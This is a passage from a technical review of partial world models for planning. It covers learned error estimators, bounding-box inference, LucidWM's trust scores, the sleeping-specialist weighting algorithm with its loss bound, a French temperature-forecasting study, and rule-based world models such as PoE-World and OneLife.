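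Error estimates can also fail within a single task. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) studied learned predictions of errors in a vehicle's estimated state. A predictor that helped on average didn't help in every part of a manoeuvre, because the states changed as the vehicle moved from its approach to the final alignment. An error estimator is therefore also reliable only in some states, and a planner that relies on it can move outside them.

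### Collecting the errors that matter

The two-arm rope experiment used about 140,000 recorded transitions, too many to collect on a real robot. Mitrano later reduced the number needed by creating extra training examples from recorded ones, moving the rope and grippers together to another part of the scene while preserving their contacts. In simulation, with about 3,000 original examples, the extra examples raised success from 48% to 70%. On a real robot, success rose from 7 of 26 attempts to 13 of 26, a difference that could be due to chance.

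A planner that avoids states with high predicted error can't correct estimates that are too high, because it never tries the actions that would reveal the real error. Estimates that are too low get corrected when the robot eventually tries the action and records the real error. During training, Mitrano's FOCUS method therefore gives the planner a 1% chance of accepting a step it would otherwise reject.

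FOCUS also adapts the world model to the real robot, concentrating on the kinds of motion that already resemble the simulation the model came from. In simulated tests, when Mitrano adapted the model to all the data equally, it became so inaccurate that the planner, restricted to steps with low predicted error, never found a path to the goal. On the real robot, FOCUS succeeded in 15 of 32 attempts, compared with 11 of 32 for adapting to all the data and planning without an error estimator. This difference could be due to chance.

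LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, choose which plans to execute so that the robot learns the most useful errors first. Their estimator is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ. The planner accepts a transition if

μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) < d_max.

Early in training, β is −2, so the planner accepts transitions where the error might be small. β then rises gradually to 2, the cautious setting the planner also uses in testing. In each round, the planner proposes several routes to a goal, and the robot executes the one with the best combination of low predicted error and high uncertainty.

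This estimator can reject unfamiliar states only if its uncertainty, σ, grows enough. During learning, LaGrassa and colleagues assume an error of zero before any data, so μ returns to zero far from the data. Their limit is 0.1, so the planner rejects a transition there if σ rises to 0.06 (a bound of 0.12) but accepts every unexplored transition if σ rises only to 0.04 (a bound of 0.08). As with the Gaussian-process committees, a kernel that treats the ramp as similar to level ice would keep σ low there.

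LaGrassa and colleagues tested the method on a grid with icy cells where the robot slips backwards, then on a robot that waters a plant. In the watering robot's model, water poured above the pot goes in, but in reality leaves can deflect it. The robot learned to pour from below the leaves. They report an improvement of about 80% after only four real trajectories, although each round of testing had just five pours. They kept the watering problem small by giving the estimator only the action as input, and they note that Gaussian processes don't scale directly to high-dimensional states.

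An accurate precondition doesn't guarantee that the planner can use it. In one comparison, an estimator trained on random actions classified transitions well both inside and outside the precondition, but the planner never found a route to the goal because the estimator lacked data on the few transitions the task required. Mitrano likewise found that the rope classifier's accuracy poorly predicted its usefulness in planning.

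### Why rare failures can look small

Selective planning means using a learned model only where it is reliable and otherwise learning from real experience. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) study selective planning with a single model that is too simple for its environment. More data can't correct such a model, and the copies in an ensemble may all learn the same wrong prediction.

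A model can also predict the variance of the outcome, so that the agent relies on it less where the variance is high. But this variance depends on how often each possible outcome occurred in training. Suppose a braking model has no input for the road surface. If 10% of its training stops were on ice, the standard deviation of the stopping distance is about 2.1 m. If 1% were on ice, it is only 0.7 m, although the next icy stop will be just as long. The range between the shortest and longest possible stops is 7.14 m in both cases.

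A model deviation estimator has the same problem when its inputs leave out the cause of the error. Suppose model A's estimator also has no input for the surface. LaGrassa and Kroemer's loss penalizes underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates. With that loss, the estimator predicts an error in stopping distance of 1.79 m if 10% of the recorded stops were on ice and 0.21 m if 1% were. The real error on ice is 7.14 m. The heavier penalty helps, but an engineer who rarely tests on ice still gets an estimate that is much too low.

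Talvitie and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent that walks down a hallway and wins a prize if it arrives at the right moment. Two lights both turn on to signal a win. The model can't predict the right moment, so it gives each light an independent one-in-three chance of turning on, which makes the predicted chance of a win 1 in 9. With ten lights the task is the same, but the predicted chance falls to 1 in 59,049, and the predicted variance from winning or losing falls by a factor of about 5,800. A sample of 40 predicted arrivals includes at least one win 99% of the time with two lights but only 0.07% of the time with ten. In the ten-light version, agents that used sampled predictions to judge a hand-coded model did worse than Q-learning, which uses no model.

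Their alternative, bounding-box inference, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every state variable at each step of a rollout. From these it derives a range for the value that the agent would learn. The agent combines rollouts of up to five steps, and the weight of the i-step one is

w_i = exp(−u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−u_j / τ),

where u_i is the width of its range and τ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The first step is real experience, so its u is zero. If all the predicted steps are very uncertain, nearly all the weight goes to real experience. This is a soft weighting that can still reject the model, because one of the options doesn't use it.

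With a hand-coded model, bounding-box inference did equally well with two and ten lights. With learned models, it beat Q-learning in both versions. Results were less clear on Acrobot, a standard task of swinging up a two-link arm. Agents that used the model everywhere did worse than Q-learning. Bounding-box inference avoided that failure, but agents using simpler measures of uncertainty sometimes learned faster.

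The bounds can also be too wide or too narrow. In a neural network they may widen at every layer, so the agent uses the model less than it could. They can be too narrow because the neural-network version uses the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcomes as its limits, so an outcome that made up 1% of the data could fall outside them. Talvitie and colleagues acknowledge that the learned bounds may rest on too little data.

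### Estimates for large learned world models

Work on model deviation estimators continues in robotics, for example in *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025). For large learned world models, however, researchers more often estimate uncertainty from the model itself than learn from its recorded errors. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement, shorter rollouts and penalties on uncertain rewards. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) studies calibrated uncertainty for generated video, and *ConfAL-WM* (2026) uses a model's confidence to guide data collection. *MEND* (2026) scores each predicted latent state and tries to correct the suspicious parts.

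Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, train a world model to estimate how much experience supports each prediction. Their method, LucidWM, applies to models like Dreamer whose latent states consist of categories. Such a model normally converts its scores for the categories into probabilities, which discards the overall size of the scores. LucidWM treats the scores as amounts of evidence. If they add up to S, the doubt about the transition is

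u = W / (W + S),

where W is the weight of the prior. With W = 2, 198 units of evidence give a doubt of 1%, and 2 units give 50%. A penalty during training pulls the evidence towards zero, while the ordinary prediction loss keeps it up for the transitions that the agent has experienced. Unfamiliar combinations of state and action should then have little evidence, even if the prediction itself looks certain.

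The method multiplies trust along a rollout, because each predicted state depends on all the earlier ones. The trust in one step is (1 − u)/0.99, which equals 1 at the minimum doubt of 1%. If every step has a doubt of 5%, about 54% of the trust remains after 15 steps. At 20% doubt, 4% remains. Wen and colleagues prove that if the agent's value estimates are correct, the bias in the return it learns from is at most

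Σ_j γ^j · λ^j · C_j · δ_j,

where δ_j is the model's one-step error at depth j, C_j is the trust remaining there, and γ and λ are fixed discount factors. Doubt makes this bound smaller only if it rises before the error does. If the model is confidently wrong, C_j stays near 1 and the bound is no better than without the method.

Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other uncertainty measures on four world models. In one demonstration, LucidWM gave a warning before each of a simulated walker's 20 falls, while prediction entropy, the usual measure, gave no warning of any of them. In a navigation test, acting on the trust estimates cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190. This is direct evidence that such estimates can improve decisions, but it comes from a single controlled case.

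LucidWM scores plans by multiplying each predicted reward by the remaining trust, so low trust makes a dangerous plan look better. If a crash counts as −100 and the remaining trust is 10%, the plan loses only 10 points. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by also using trust as a veto, so the planner abandons a course of action when trust falls sharply.

Like the density weights, LucidWM's doubt reflects how much experience a model has in a region, not how well it predicts there. Measuring errors is hard in video models because it isn't obvious which errors to count. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) shows that a blurry video of a robot arm can lead to a better action than a convincing one. It also argues that when the training data cover the planner's decisions poorly, reducing the model's error requires better coverage. The same should hold for an error estimator, since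 its labels come only from actions the robot has executed.

The encoder can also cause errors. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) separates failures of the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder, and notes that early errors carry over into later stages. If an encoder represents an icy floor as a dry one, an estimator that receives only the latent state will predict the model's error for a dry floor.

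Errors are hard to compare when choosing among several large world models, because separately trained models usually have their own encoders. An error of 0.1 may be trivial in one latent space but large enough to cause a crash in another. LucidWM's uncertainty estimates may not be comparable between models either, because they depend on the strength of the penalty used to train each one. Engineers would have to measure every model's error on a common scale, such as the error in the robot's predicted speed or distance from the wall.

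## Weighting models that may abstain

A partial model makes predictions in some situations and none in others. If model A makes no predictions on ice, engineers don't have to estimate its error there and can weight it by its record on the floors where it did predict. But Bayesian averaging needs a prediction from every model every time, so it requires a substitute for each missing one.

### Why 50:50 is not an abstention

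The magician from the discussion of fixed weights used one trick on odd flips and another on even flips. Suppose that, among ten friends, Ana knows the odd trick and Ben knows the even one. Choosing one friend for odd flips and one for even flips gives 100 pairs to average over. One possible shortcut is to split each friend into two forecasters, which makes only 20. One version of Ana gives her forecasts on odd flips and says 50:50 on even flips, and the other does the reverse.

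This fails if, for example, odd flips come up heads 80% of the time, as Ana says, and even flips always come up heads, as Ben says. Ana-on-odd loses 0.50 nats on an average odd flip, which is the lowest average loss possible, and another 0.69 nats on every even flip because she says 50:50. Ben-on-even loses 0.69 nats on each odd flip and nothing on the even ones, so he gains an average of half a nat on her every two flips. After 40 flips he leads by about 10 nats, or 22,000 to 1. The combined forecast for the next odd flip is then about 50% heads, although Ana's forecast is 80%. Even with equal weights, Ben's 50:50 would have diluted her forecast to 65%.

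A 50:50 forecast is a definite claim about the coin, and it incurs log loss like any other forecast. An ice model that gave even odds of stopping in time on every dry floor would likewise lose weight with each dry stop and have little left when the robot reached the ice.

### Averaging only the models that are awake

Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, solved this problem for online prediction, in which a forecaster learns each outcome before predicting the next. They call a predictor that may abstain a specialist, and say it is awake when it predicts and asleep when it abstains. An early application sorted news articles by topic, using specialists that each predicted only when a particular word or combination of words appeared in the article.

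Each specialist i has a weight p_i, and the weights of all specialists, awake or asleep, sum to 1. If E is the set of awake specialists and x_i(y) is the probability that specialist i gives to outcome y, the combined forecast is

q(y) = Σ_{i∈E} p_i · x_i(y) / Σ_{i∈E} p_i.

The local weight of an awake specialist is therefore its share of the awake weight. After outcome y, each awake specialist gets the new weight

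p_i · x_i(y) / q(y),

and the sleepers keep theirs. This is Bayes' rule applied within the awake group. The group's total weight stays the same, so awake specialists gain weight only from one another.

Suppose the robot brakes once on the dry floor and once on ice, and models forecast whether it will stop in time. Model A forecasts only on the dry floor, model B only on ice, and a cruder model C on both. All three start with a weight of 1/3.

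| | A | B | C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Forecast of stopping, dry floor | 0.9 | asleep | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Weight after the robot stops | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.267 | |
| Forecast of stopping, ice | asleep | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Weight after the robot fails to stop | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | |

On the dry floor, A's weight becomes 0.333 · 0.9/0.75 = 0.40 and C's becomes 0.333 · 0.6/0.75 = 0.267. If B had predicted 50:50 instead of abstaining, its weight would have dropped to 0.25 because of a floor outside its reliable region. On ice, the agent failed to stop. B had given that outcome a probability of 0.9, while the combined forecast had given it 0.68, so B's weight rises to 0.333 · 0.9/0.68 = 0.44.

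The ice round also changes the forecast on the dry floor. A's share of the awake weight there rises from 60% after the first round to 72% after the second, because C lost weight on ice. This is reasonable if a model that fails on one surface is likely to fail on others, but C may still be good on dry floors. Engineers can avoid the problem by entering C as two specialists, one awake on the dry floor and the other on ice, each with its own record.

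### The loss bound and its proof

Let ℓ_t be the log loss of the combined forecast in round t, and ℓ_{t,i} that of specialist i. Freund and colleagues' Theorem 1 holds for any comparison distribution u over the specialists:

Σ_i u_i · Σ_{t: i awake} (ℓ_t − ℓ_{t,i}) ≤ Σ_i u_i · ln(u_i / p_i),

where p_i is the starting weight. The right-hand side is the relative entropy between u and the starting weights, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The theorem makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. An adversary may choose the outcomes, the forecasts and even who is awake.

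The proof tracks the relative entropy between u and the current weights. In one round it falls by Σ_i u_i · ln(new p_i / old p_i). Sleeping specialists contribute nothing, since their weights don't change. For an awake specialist, the ratio is x_i(y)/q(y), and its logarithm is ℓ_t − ℓ_{t,i}. The total fall over all rounds therefore equals the left-hand side of the theorem. Relative entropy can't go below zero, so it can't fall by more than its starting value, which is the right-hand side.

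Putting all of u on one specialist gives the most useful special case:

Σ_{t: i awake} (ℓ_t − ℓ_{t,i}) ≤ ln(1/p_i).

Over the rounds when specialist i is awake, the combined forecast's total loss exceeds i's by at most ln(1/p_i). The bound holds because the update rule multiplies i's weight by exp(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t,i}) in each of those rounds, and no weight can exceed 1. In the braking example, the limit is ln 3, or 1.1 nats, for each model. On ice, the combined forecast lost 0.28 nats more than B, so B's weight grew by a factor of e^0.28 = 1.33.

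The general theorem also covers teams of specialists. With ten models and 20 known regions, engineers can create 200 specialists, one for each combination of model and region. Suppose u is uniform over the 20 specialists that pair each region with its best model. One of these is awake in each round, and the theorem limits the total extra loss to 20 · ln 10, or 46 nats, the same limit as for Bayesian averaging over all 10^20 assignments of models to regions. Freund and colleagues obtain similar savings when predicting each bit of a sequence from the few bits before it. For five preceding bits, 64 specialists replace about 4.3 billion lookup tables, with the same loss bound.

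The bound is weakest for rare situations, because the allowance of ln(1/p_i) doesn't shrink when a specialist is awake only a few times. With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, the allowance is 6.9 nats. If a specialist is awake for three rounds, the combined forecast could assign the real outcome only a tenth of the specialist's probability each time and still satisfy the theorem. Engineers can reduce an important specialist's allowance by giving it a larger starting weight, which leaves less weight for the others.

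In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, Chernov and Vovk (2009) extend the bound to other losses. For squared error on yes-or-no outcomes, it is half as large, ½ · ln(1/p_i). Under certain conditions, they also let each expert use its own loss function, and the learner still does nearly as well as each expert by that expert's loss. In 2022, Tosh and Hsu used the idea of counting regret only over awake rounds to train one predictor that does well on each of several groups, according to *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026).

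### Sleepers that agree with the rest

The specialist algorithm can also be read as ordinary Bayesian averaging with a better stand-in for the missing forecasts. In this reading, which Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, credit to Chernov and Vovk, a sleeper's forecast is whatever the combined forecast turns out to be. This sounds circular, because the combined forecast is an average that includes the sleepers. But the equation has a single solution. In the dry-floor round above it is

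q = ⅓ · 0.9 + ⅓ · 0.6 + ⅓ · q,

so ⅔ · q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, the average of the two awake models. Bayes' rule then multiplies B's weight by q/q = 1, which leaves it unchanged. Every specialist has become a complete model, and the usual Bayesian guarantees apply. The 50:50 shortcut failed because it used a fixed number where the right stand-in depends on the other forecasts. Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, study whether idealised universal induction can represent such sleepers.

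Koolen and colleagues compare this to a democracy, where people who abstain in effect endorse the choice of those who vote. If C is the only model that makes a forecast on some surface, the combined forecast is C's, however small C's weight is, and A and B are treated as agreeing with it. This is awkward for a planner because the combined forecast is no less confident when A and B abstain.

Koolen and colleagues use specialists to learn which models are good in several tasks at once. Suppose a robot has 100 models and meets 50 labelled surfaces, and two of the models together cover all the surfaces. A separate Bayesian average on each surface could lose up to 230 nats more than the best choice of models. Their method instead creates a specialist for every combination of a model and a set of surfaces. If the designers know in advance that two models suffice, this method loses at most 77 nats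 more than the best choice. The number of specialists is very large, but the calculation needs only one weight per model and surface.

This method gives a model that has done well on many surfaces a higher starting weight on a new one. That is a reasonable default when there is no record for the new surface, but it assumes that the same models tend to work well on new and old surfaces.

### Temperature forecasts in France

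*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) tested abstention on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations between March 2020 and September 2023. It combined 11 forecasts. Six came from three weather models, each with and without statistical correction, and five were quantiles of an ensemble. For example, the ensemble gives a 10% chance that the actual temperature will be below its 10% quantile.

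The 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% quantiles are too cold or too warm on average, so a standard online method for weighting the forecasts soon gave them almost no weight. Yet the extreme quantiles are sometimes the only good forecasts, such as during an unexpected cold spell. Bayesian averaging fails to use the ice model because its weights concentrate in the same way.

Pfitzner and colleagues therefore made these four forecasts specialists and kept the other seven always active. To decide when to activate the specialists, they trained boosted regression trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the error of the standard combination without the four specialists. The inputs included how much the forecasts disagreed and how wrong they had been a few hours into the current run. The two cold quantiles become active if the trees predict that the combination will be at least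 0.5°C too warm, and the two warm quantiles become active if the trees predict that it will be at least 0.5°C too cold. Otherwise all four stay inactive. They retrain the trees before each forecast on the past data for that station and forecast horizon.

The overall improvement was small. The root-mean-square error fell from 1.24°C to 1.21°C, and the 95th-percentile error fell from 2.53°C to 2.46°C. The reduction in root-mean-square error was statistically significant for 36% of the combinations of station and horizon, and the reduction in 95th-percentile error for 6%. The specialists also did slightly better overall than the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight, which had an error of 1.23°C. However, the fixed weights were significantly better in 23% of the combinations.

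Gains were larger in difficult conditions. When November and December temperatures were within a degree of freezing, which makes it hard to forecast whether rain or snow will fall, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C. In December 2021 at Chamonix, in the Alps, every forecast except the two cold quantiles was far too warm. The standard combination kept relying on the forecast with the best past record, while the version with specialists activated the cold quantiles and made smaller errors. At four stations, however, including Montpellier and Perpignan, activating specialists tended not to reduce the large errors.

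The wake-up rule scored only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is always right. Perfect predictions of when to wake the specialists would have reduced the error to 1.08°C, and the real rule achieved about a fifth of that possible gain. Pfitzner and colleagues also calculated an error of 0.89°C for specialists that are perfect whenever they wake up, and they conclude that better specialists would help more than a better rule. But this comparison favors the specialists by assuming they have zero error when awake, which no real forecast achieves.

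This is good evidence that abstention can keep a usually poor model available for the few occasions when it is the best one. These occasions are like the ice in the braking example, since one of the forecasts was close to the truth. Unlike a plan, a weather forecast doesn't affect what happens next, and the real temperature is always observed later and used to correct the weights.

### Someone has to decide who is awake

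Freund and colleagues' algorithm takes the list of awake specialists as input. The theorem holds for any list, but its guarantee is weak if the list is bad, because it compares the combined forecast's loss with the specialists' losses in the rounds when they were awake, including rounds when they should have been asleep.

Waking a model by mistake even once can distort the weights for a long time. In the record of 100 stops, using the wrong braking model added about 102 nats to the loss. If A is mistakenly awake for one icy stop that C predicts well, A falls about 100 nats behind C. If A's forecasts on the dry floor are half a nat better than C's per stop, A needs about 200 dry stops to catch up, and until then the planner relies mostly on C. The theorem still holds throughout, because A's own loss on ice loosens the bound on the combined forecast's loss.

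Any of the earlier methods could determine which models are awake. In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen propose models that determine when they are active, such as a weather model that is active only when the prediction is about the weather. A model could also be awake where its training data are dense, or where an estimator predicts a small error. Its weight would then also depend on its record, which corrects for models that look reliable by these tests but predict badly. But errors in the tests would still affect the weights. On the icy ramp, for example, the error estimator's mistake would leave B as the only model awake, so B would get all the weight.

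When the regime can't be identified from the current state, Koolen and colleagues' method can average over all possible patterns of waking and sleeping. They show that this needs only two weights per model, one for awake and one for asleep, with a small share moving between them at each step. A model that did well in the past keeps weight while it sleeps, so it can return quickly when its regime comes back. A robot that alternates between dry floor and ice therefore doesn't have to relearn the ice each time. Every switch enters the loss bound twice, once when the old model goes to sleep and once when the new one wakes. As with Doya and colleagues' weights, the weights can change only after the robot makes a bad prediction.

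If no model is awake, the average divides zero by zero. Chernov and Vovk allow the learner to predict anything in such a round, because their bound counts no loss there. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* assumes that at least one expert is always awake. A planner, though, can use the fact that no model is awake, because it shows that the state is outside every model's declared region.

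### A small total loss can include a crash

The theorem limits the total extra loss over all rounds, but the full amount can occur in a single round. For example, if 1,000 specialists have equal weights and are all awake, one may give a crash a probability of 99% while the rest give it practically none. The combined forecast then puts the crash risk at about 0.1%, so a planner that accepts risks below 1% goes ahead, and the robot crashes. The extra loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is the most the theorem allows. The specialist that predicted the crash gets practically all the weight only after the crash has happened.

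Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make a similar criticism of online learning in general. Its usual goal is for average regret to go to zero, where regret is how much worse the learner does than some benchmark. An agent can reach that goal and still make any number of serious mistakes, so the goal makes sense only if every mistake can be repaired. The specialist bound is stricter because it keeps the total extra loss below a constant. But it cannot ensure that the total chance of catastrophe, beyond that of a human mentor, goes to zero as the run gets longer, which is what Plaut and colleagues want.

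An agent with a 99% chance of surviving each step has a high average survival rate, but only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. The objective therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding them. The planning agent can ask a mentor for help, so it doesn't have to learn about danger by trying actions.

Log loss also doesn't depend on what is at stake. Underestimating the probability of the actual outcome by a given factor adds the same loss whether the robot is about to scratch a box or hit a person. A specialist's weight can therefore grow large over thousands of harmless predictions and stay large for a prediction where an error could injure someone.

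### Records from visited states

A specialist's record contains only outcomes that the robot has observed. If the planner compares 9,000 rollouts and executes one action sequence, the robot never observes the outcomes of the others, so the theorem doesn't cover the forecasts that led the planner to reject them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows the same limit for Bayesian agents. Under the paper's conditions, the agent learns the true value of the behaviour it follows, but not necessarily of actions it doesn't take. A specialist whose forecasts about ice were too pessimistic could keep its weight because the planner would avoid the ice.

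Whether a model wakes up during a rollout also depends on predicted states. Suppose a patch of ice lies two metres ahead, and model A predicts that the robot will stop before reaching it. The rollout never reaches the ice, so model B, which covers the patch, never wakes up. If the floor is more slippery than A predicts and the real robot slides onto the ice, it is following a plan that was never checked against B.

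Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much the gap between training and planning can cost. Suppose an agent plans well with a model learned from a fixed set of data. Compared with any alternative policy, its extra expected cost is at most

½ · (c_plan + c_alt) · H · ε,

plus any error in the planning itself. Here ε is the model's average error on the training distribution, and H converts prediction error into cost. The factor c_plan is the largest ratio between how often the agent's plans visit some state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the training distribution, and c_alt is the same ratio for the alternative policy.

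Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, so that the total cost can't exceed 10. Then H is 90. With ε = 0.01 and both ratios equal to 1, the extra cost is at most 0.9. If the plans visit some state-action pair 100 times as often as the training data did, the bound rises to about 45, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 10 anyway. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight, so the loss does reach it in some cases. A specialist with an excellent record has a small ε on the rounds when it was awake, but c_plan depends on where the planner goes next.

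Their remedy is to let the agent act on its plans and learn from what happens. In each round, half of the new data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as expert demonstrations. The agent then fits its model to all the data so far and plans again. Any online learner whose average regret goes to zero can do the fitting, and the guarantee no longer depends on c_plan. It requires that some available model fits the collected data well and that the exploration data cover the states a good policy would visit.

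Specialist weights could be part of such a loop, since they also improve with every observed outcome. But in the braking example, the data that would correct a bad plan include records of the robot hitting the wall. The loop therefore suits a simulator or a padded test track, and a real floor only if the first few mistakes are tolerable.

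## World models built from rules with stated conditions

A partial model can also be a rule, written in code, that includes the condition under which it applies. For the braking robot, a rule might predict that if the brakes are on and the floor is ice, speed falls by 0.1 m/s in the next tenth of a second. When the condition is false, the rule makes no prediction. A world model can consist of hundreds of such rules, each covering one aspect of the next state, and in current systems a language model writes most of them. Anyone who can read code can see where each rule applies, which nobody can do by reading a neural network's parameters.

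Several rules may be active at once, so their forecasts have to be combined. If rule i gives outcome y the probability p_i(y), the weighted average is

q(y) = Σ_i w_i · p_i(y).

Rule-based models usually multiply the forecasts instead, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1:

q(y) = Π_i p_i(y)^θ_i / Σ_y′ Π_i p_i(y′)^θ_i.

The exponent θ_i determines how much rule i counts, and an exponent of 0 removes the rule. In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) developed this approach, without the exponents, for data with many dimensions. Unlike an average, a product can be sharper than every forecast that goes into it, because several vague forecasts may each exclude different outcomes.

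Suppose the robot brakes on ice. Its speed could drop sharply, slightly or not at all. Rule 1 applies whenever the brakes are on and predicts that the robot will slow down. Rule 2 applies on ice and predicts that the speed won't drop sharply.

| Forecast | Sharp drop | Slight drop | No drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Rule 2 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
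| Product, exponents of 1 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The product gives the slight drop a probability of 92% because it is the only outcome that neither rule excludes. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that any expert in a product can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability near zero, which an expert in an average cannot do.

On the dry floor, rule 2 does not apply. It contributes a factor of 1 to every outcome, so the product is rule 1's forecast. Giving all three outcomes a probability of 1/3 would have the same effect, because equal factors cancel when the products are rescaled. The 50:50 forecasts that made the coin-flip shortcut fail would therefore do no harm in a product. Averaging rule 1's forecast with probabilities of 1/3, however, would raise the probability of no drop from 2% to 18%.

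A veto is dangerous when the rule is wrong. On the icy ramp, both rules are active and the robot doesn't slow down at all. The average gives this outcome 26%, but the product gives it only 4%. If the language model writes rule 1 twice, the product counts it twice and the probability falls to 0.2%. Fitting the exponents can correct for duplicates, but only where recorded outcomes show the problem. In a toy example, *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* (2026) likewise finds that a plain product exaggerates whatever its experts agree on and assigns high probability to spurious outcomes.

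### PoE-World and two Atari games

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) built world models for Pong and Montezuma's Revenge this way. For each game, an object detector turned a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames into lists of objects with positions and velocities. GPT-4o read short stretches of the recording as text, suggested causes for each change, and wrote each suggestion as a small Python function. For example, one function moves the player left when the player is standing on a conveyor belt and takes no action.

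The system turns each function into a forecast by giving most of the probability to the value the function sets and a little to every other value. If the function doesn't set an attribute, all of that attribute's values get equal probability. The system then fits the exponents to make the recorded frames as probable as possible, and deletes rules whose exponent is below 0.01. It repeats this process as the agent collects more data. The model of Montezuma's Revenge came to more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes one program for everything, produced fewer than 100 lines and predicted that the player could fly.

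To plan, the agent first uses the world model to work out which objects the player can reach from which others. It then finds the shortest route to a goal object, such as a key, and a lower-level search picks the button presses for each leg. If a leg fails in the real game, the agent updates the world model, removes the connection between those two objects and plans again.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested the agent on altered games for which it had no recording. Altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and altered Montezuma's Revenge has a new map with more ladders and enemies. PPO, a baseline in the table, is a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model.

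| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World, at most 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

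PoE-World learned far more from little data than the other methods, and altering Pong barely changed its score. But it still lost at Pong by a wide margin, while PPO won easily after enough training. In Montezuma's Revenge, 100 points means the player reached the first key. That score seems to be the best of three planning runs per model, since only five of nine runs reached the key in the original game and four of nine in the altered one.

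The agent could reach the key even though its model predicted only 31% of next frames exactly. This may be partly because hard constraints exclude impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet don't line up with the top of a conveyor belt. Without the constraints, the agent succeeded in two of nine runs in each version, while prediction accuracy barely changed. With so few runs, the difference in success could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier evidence that average accuracy predicts planning success poorly.

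The altered games rearrange objects that the rules already cover, so they are more like the ice example than the ramp example. This is still good evidence that small rules transfer to new arrangements of those objects.

### OneLife and its active laws

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method, OneLife, to a survival game in which a character gathers materials, crafts tools and fights zombies. A language model explores the game for a single life, without rewards, and a language model then writes laws to explain what changed. Each law has a precondition, which is true or false in a given state, and an effect, which predicts only a few attributes. For each attribute, the product includes only the laws that predict it and whose preconditions are true. Leaving out the uniform forecasts that PoE-World includes should mainly save computation, because exactly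 uniform factors cancel, although Khan and colleagues argue that these forecasts add noise.

In each of 23 scripted scenarios, OneLife had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The other candidates broke a rule of the game, for example by letting the character craft a tool without the materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the same laws fitted with PoE-World's method and 8.5% for random guessing. It scored higher than PoE-World's method in 16 of the 23 scenarios. This is a modest result, since OneLife was wrong more than four times out of five. The same laws without fitted exponents scored 13.0%, which is also better than with PoE-World's fitting.

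In a planning test, the model correctly predicted which of two hand-written plans would do better in each of three tasks, with some plans longer than 30 steps. Random guessing would also get all three right one time in eight. In the zombie task, fighting immediately scored 1.0 in the real game and 1.67 in the model, while crafting a sword first scored about 2.0 in both. The overestimate did not change the ranking of these two plans, but a planner searching thousands of plans could find one that the model overestimates by more.

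Two of the laws conflict. One predicts that skeletons wander at random, the other that they stay where they are, and both preconditions are always true. Suppose the wandering law gives a skeleton a one-in-three chance each of keeping its column, moving left and moving right, while the idle law gives 98%, 1% and 1%. With exponents of 1, the product gives a 98% chance of staying in the column. Lowering the idle law's exponent to 0.2 reduces this to 56%. Fitting the exponents can therefore match how often skeletons move on average. But if skeletons moved only when the player was near, no choice of exponents could capture that, because each exponent is the same in every state. Any difference in weighting between states has to come from the preconditions.

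### What the affordance theorems prove

Conditions can also be stated without code, as a list of affordances. An affordance is an action that an agent can carry out as intended in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the afforded actions in each state, then used a world model to predict the outcomes of only those actions.

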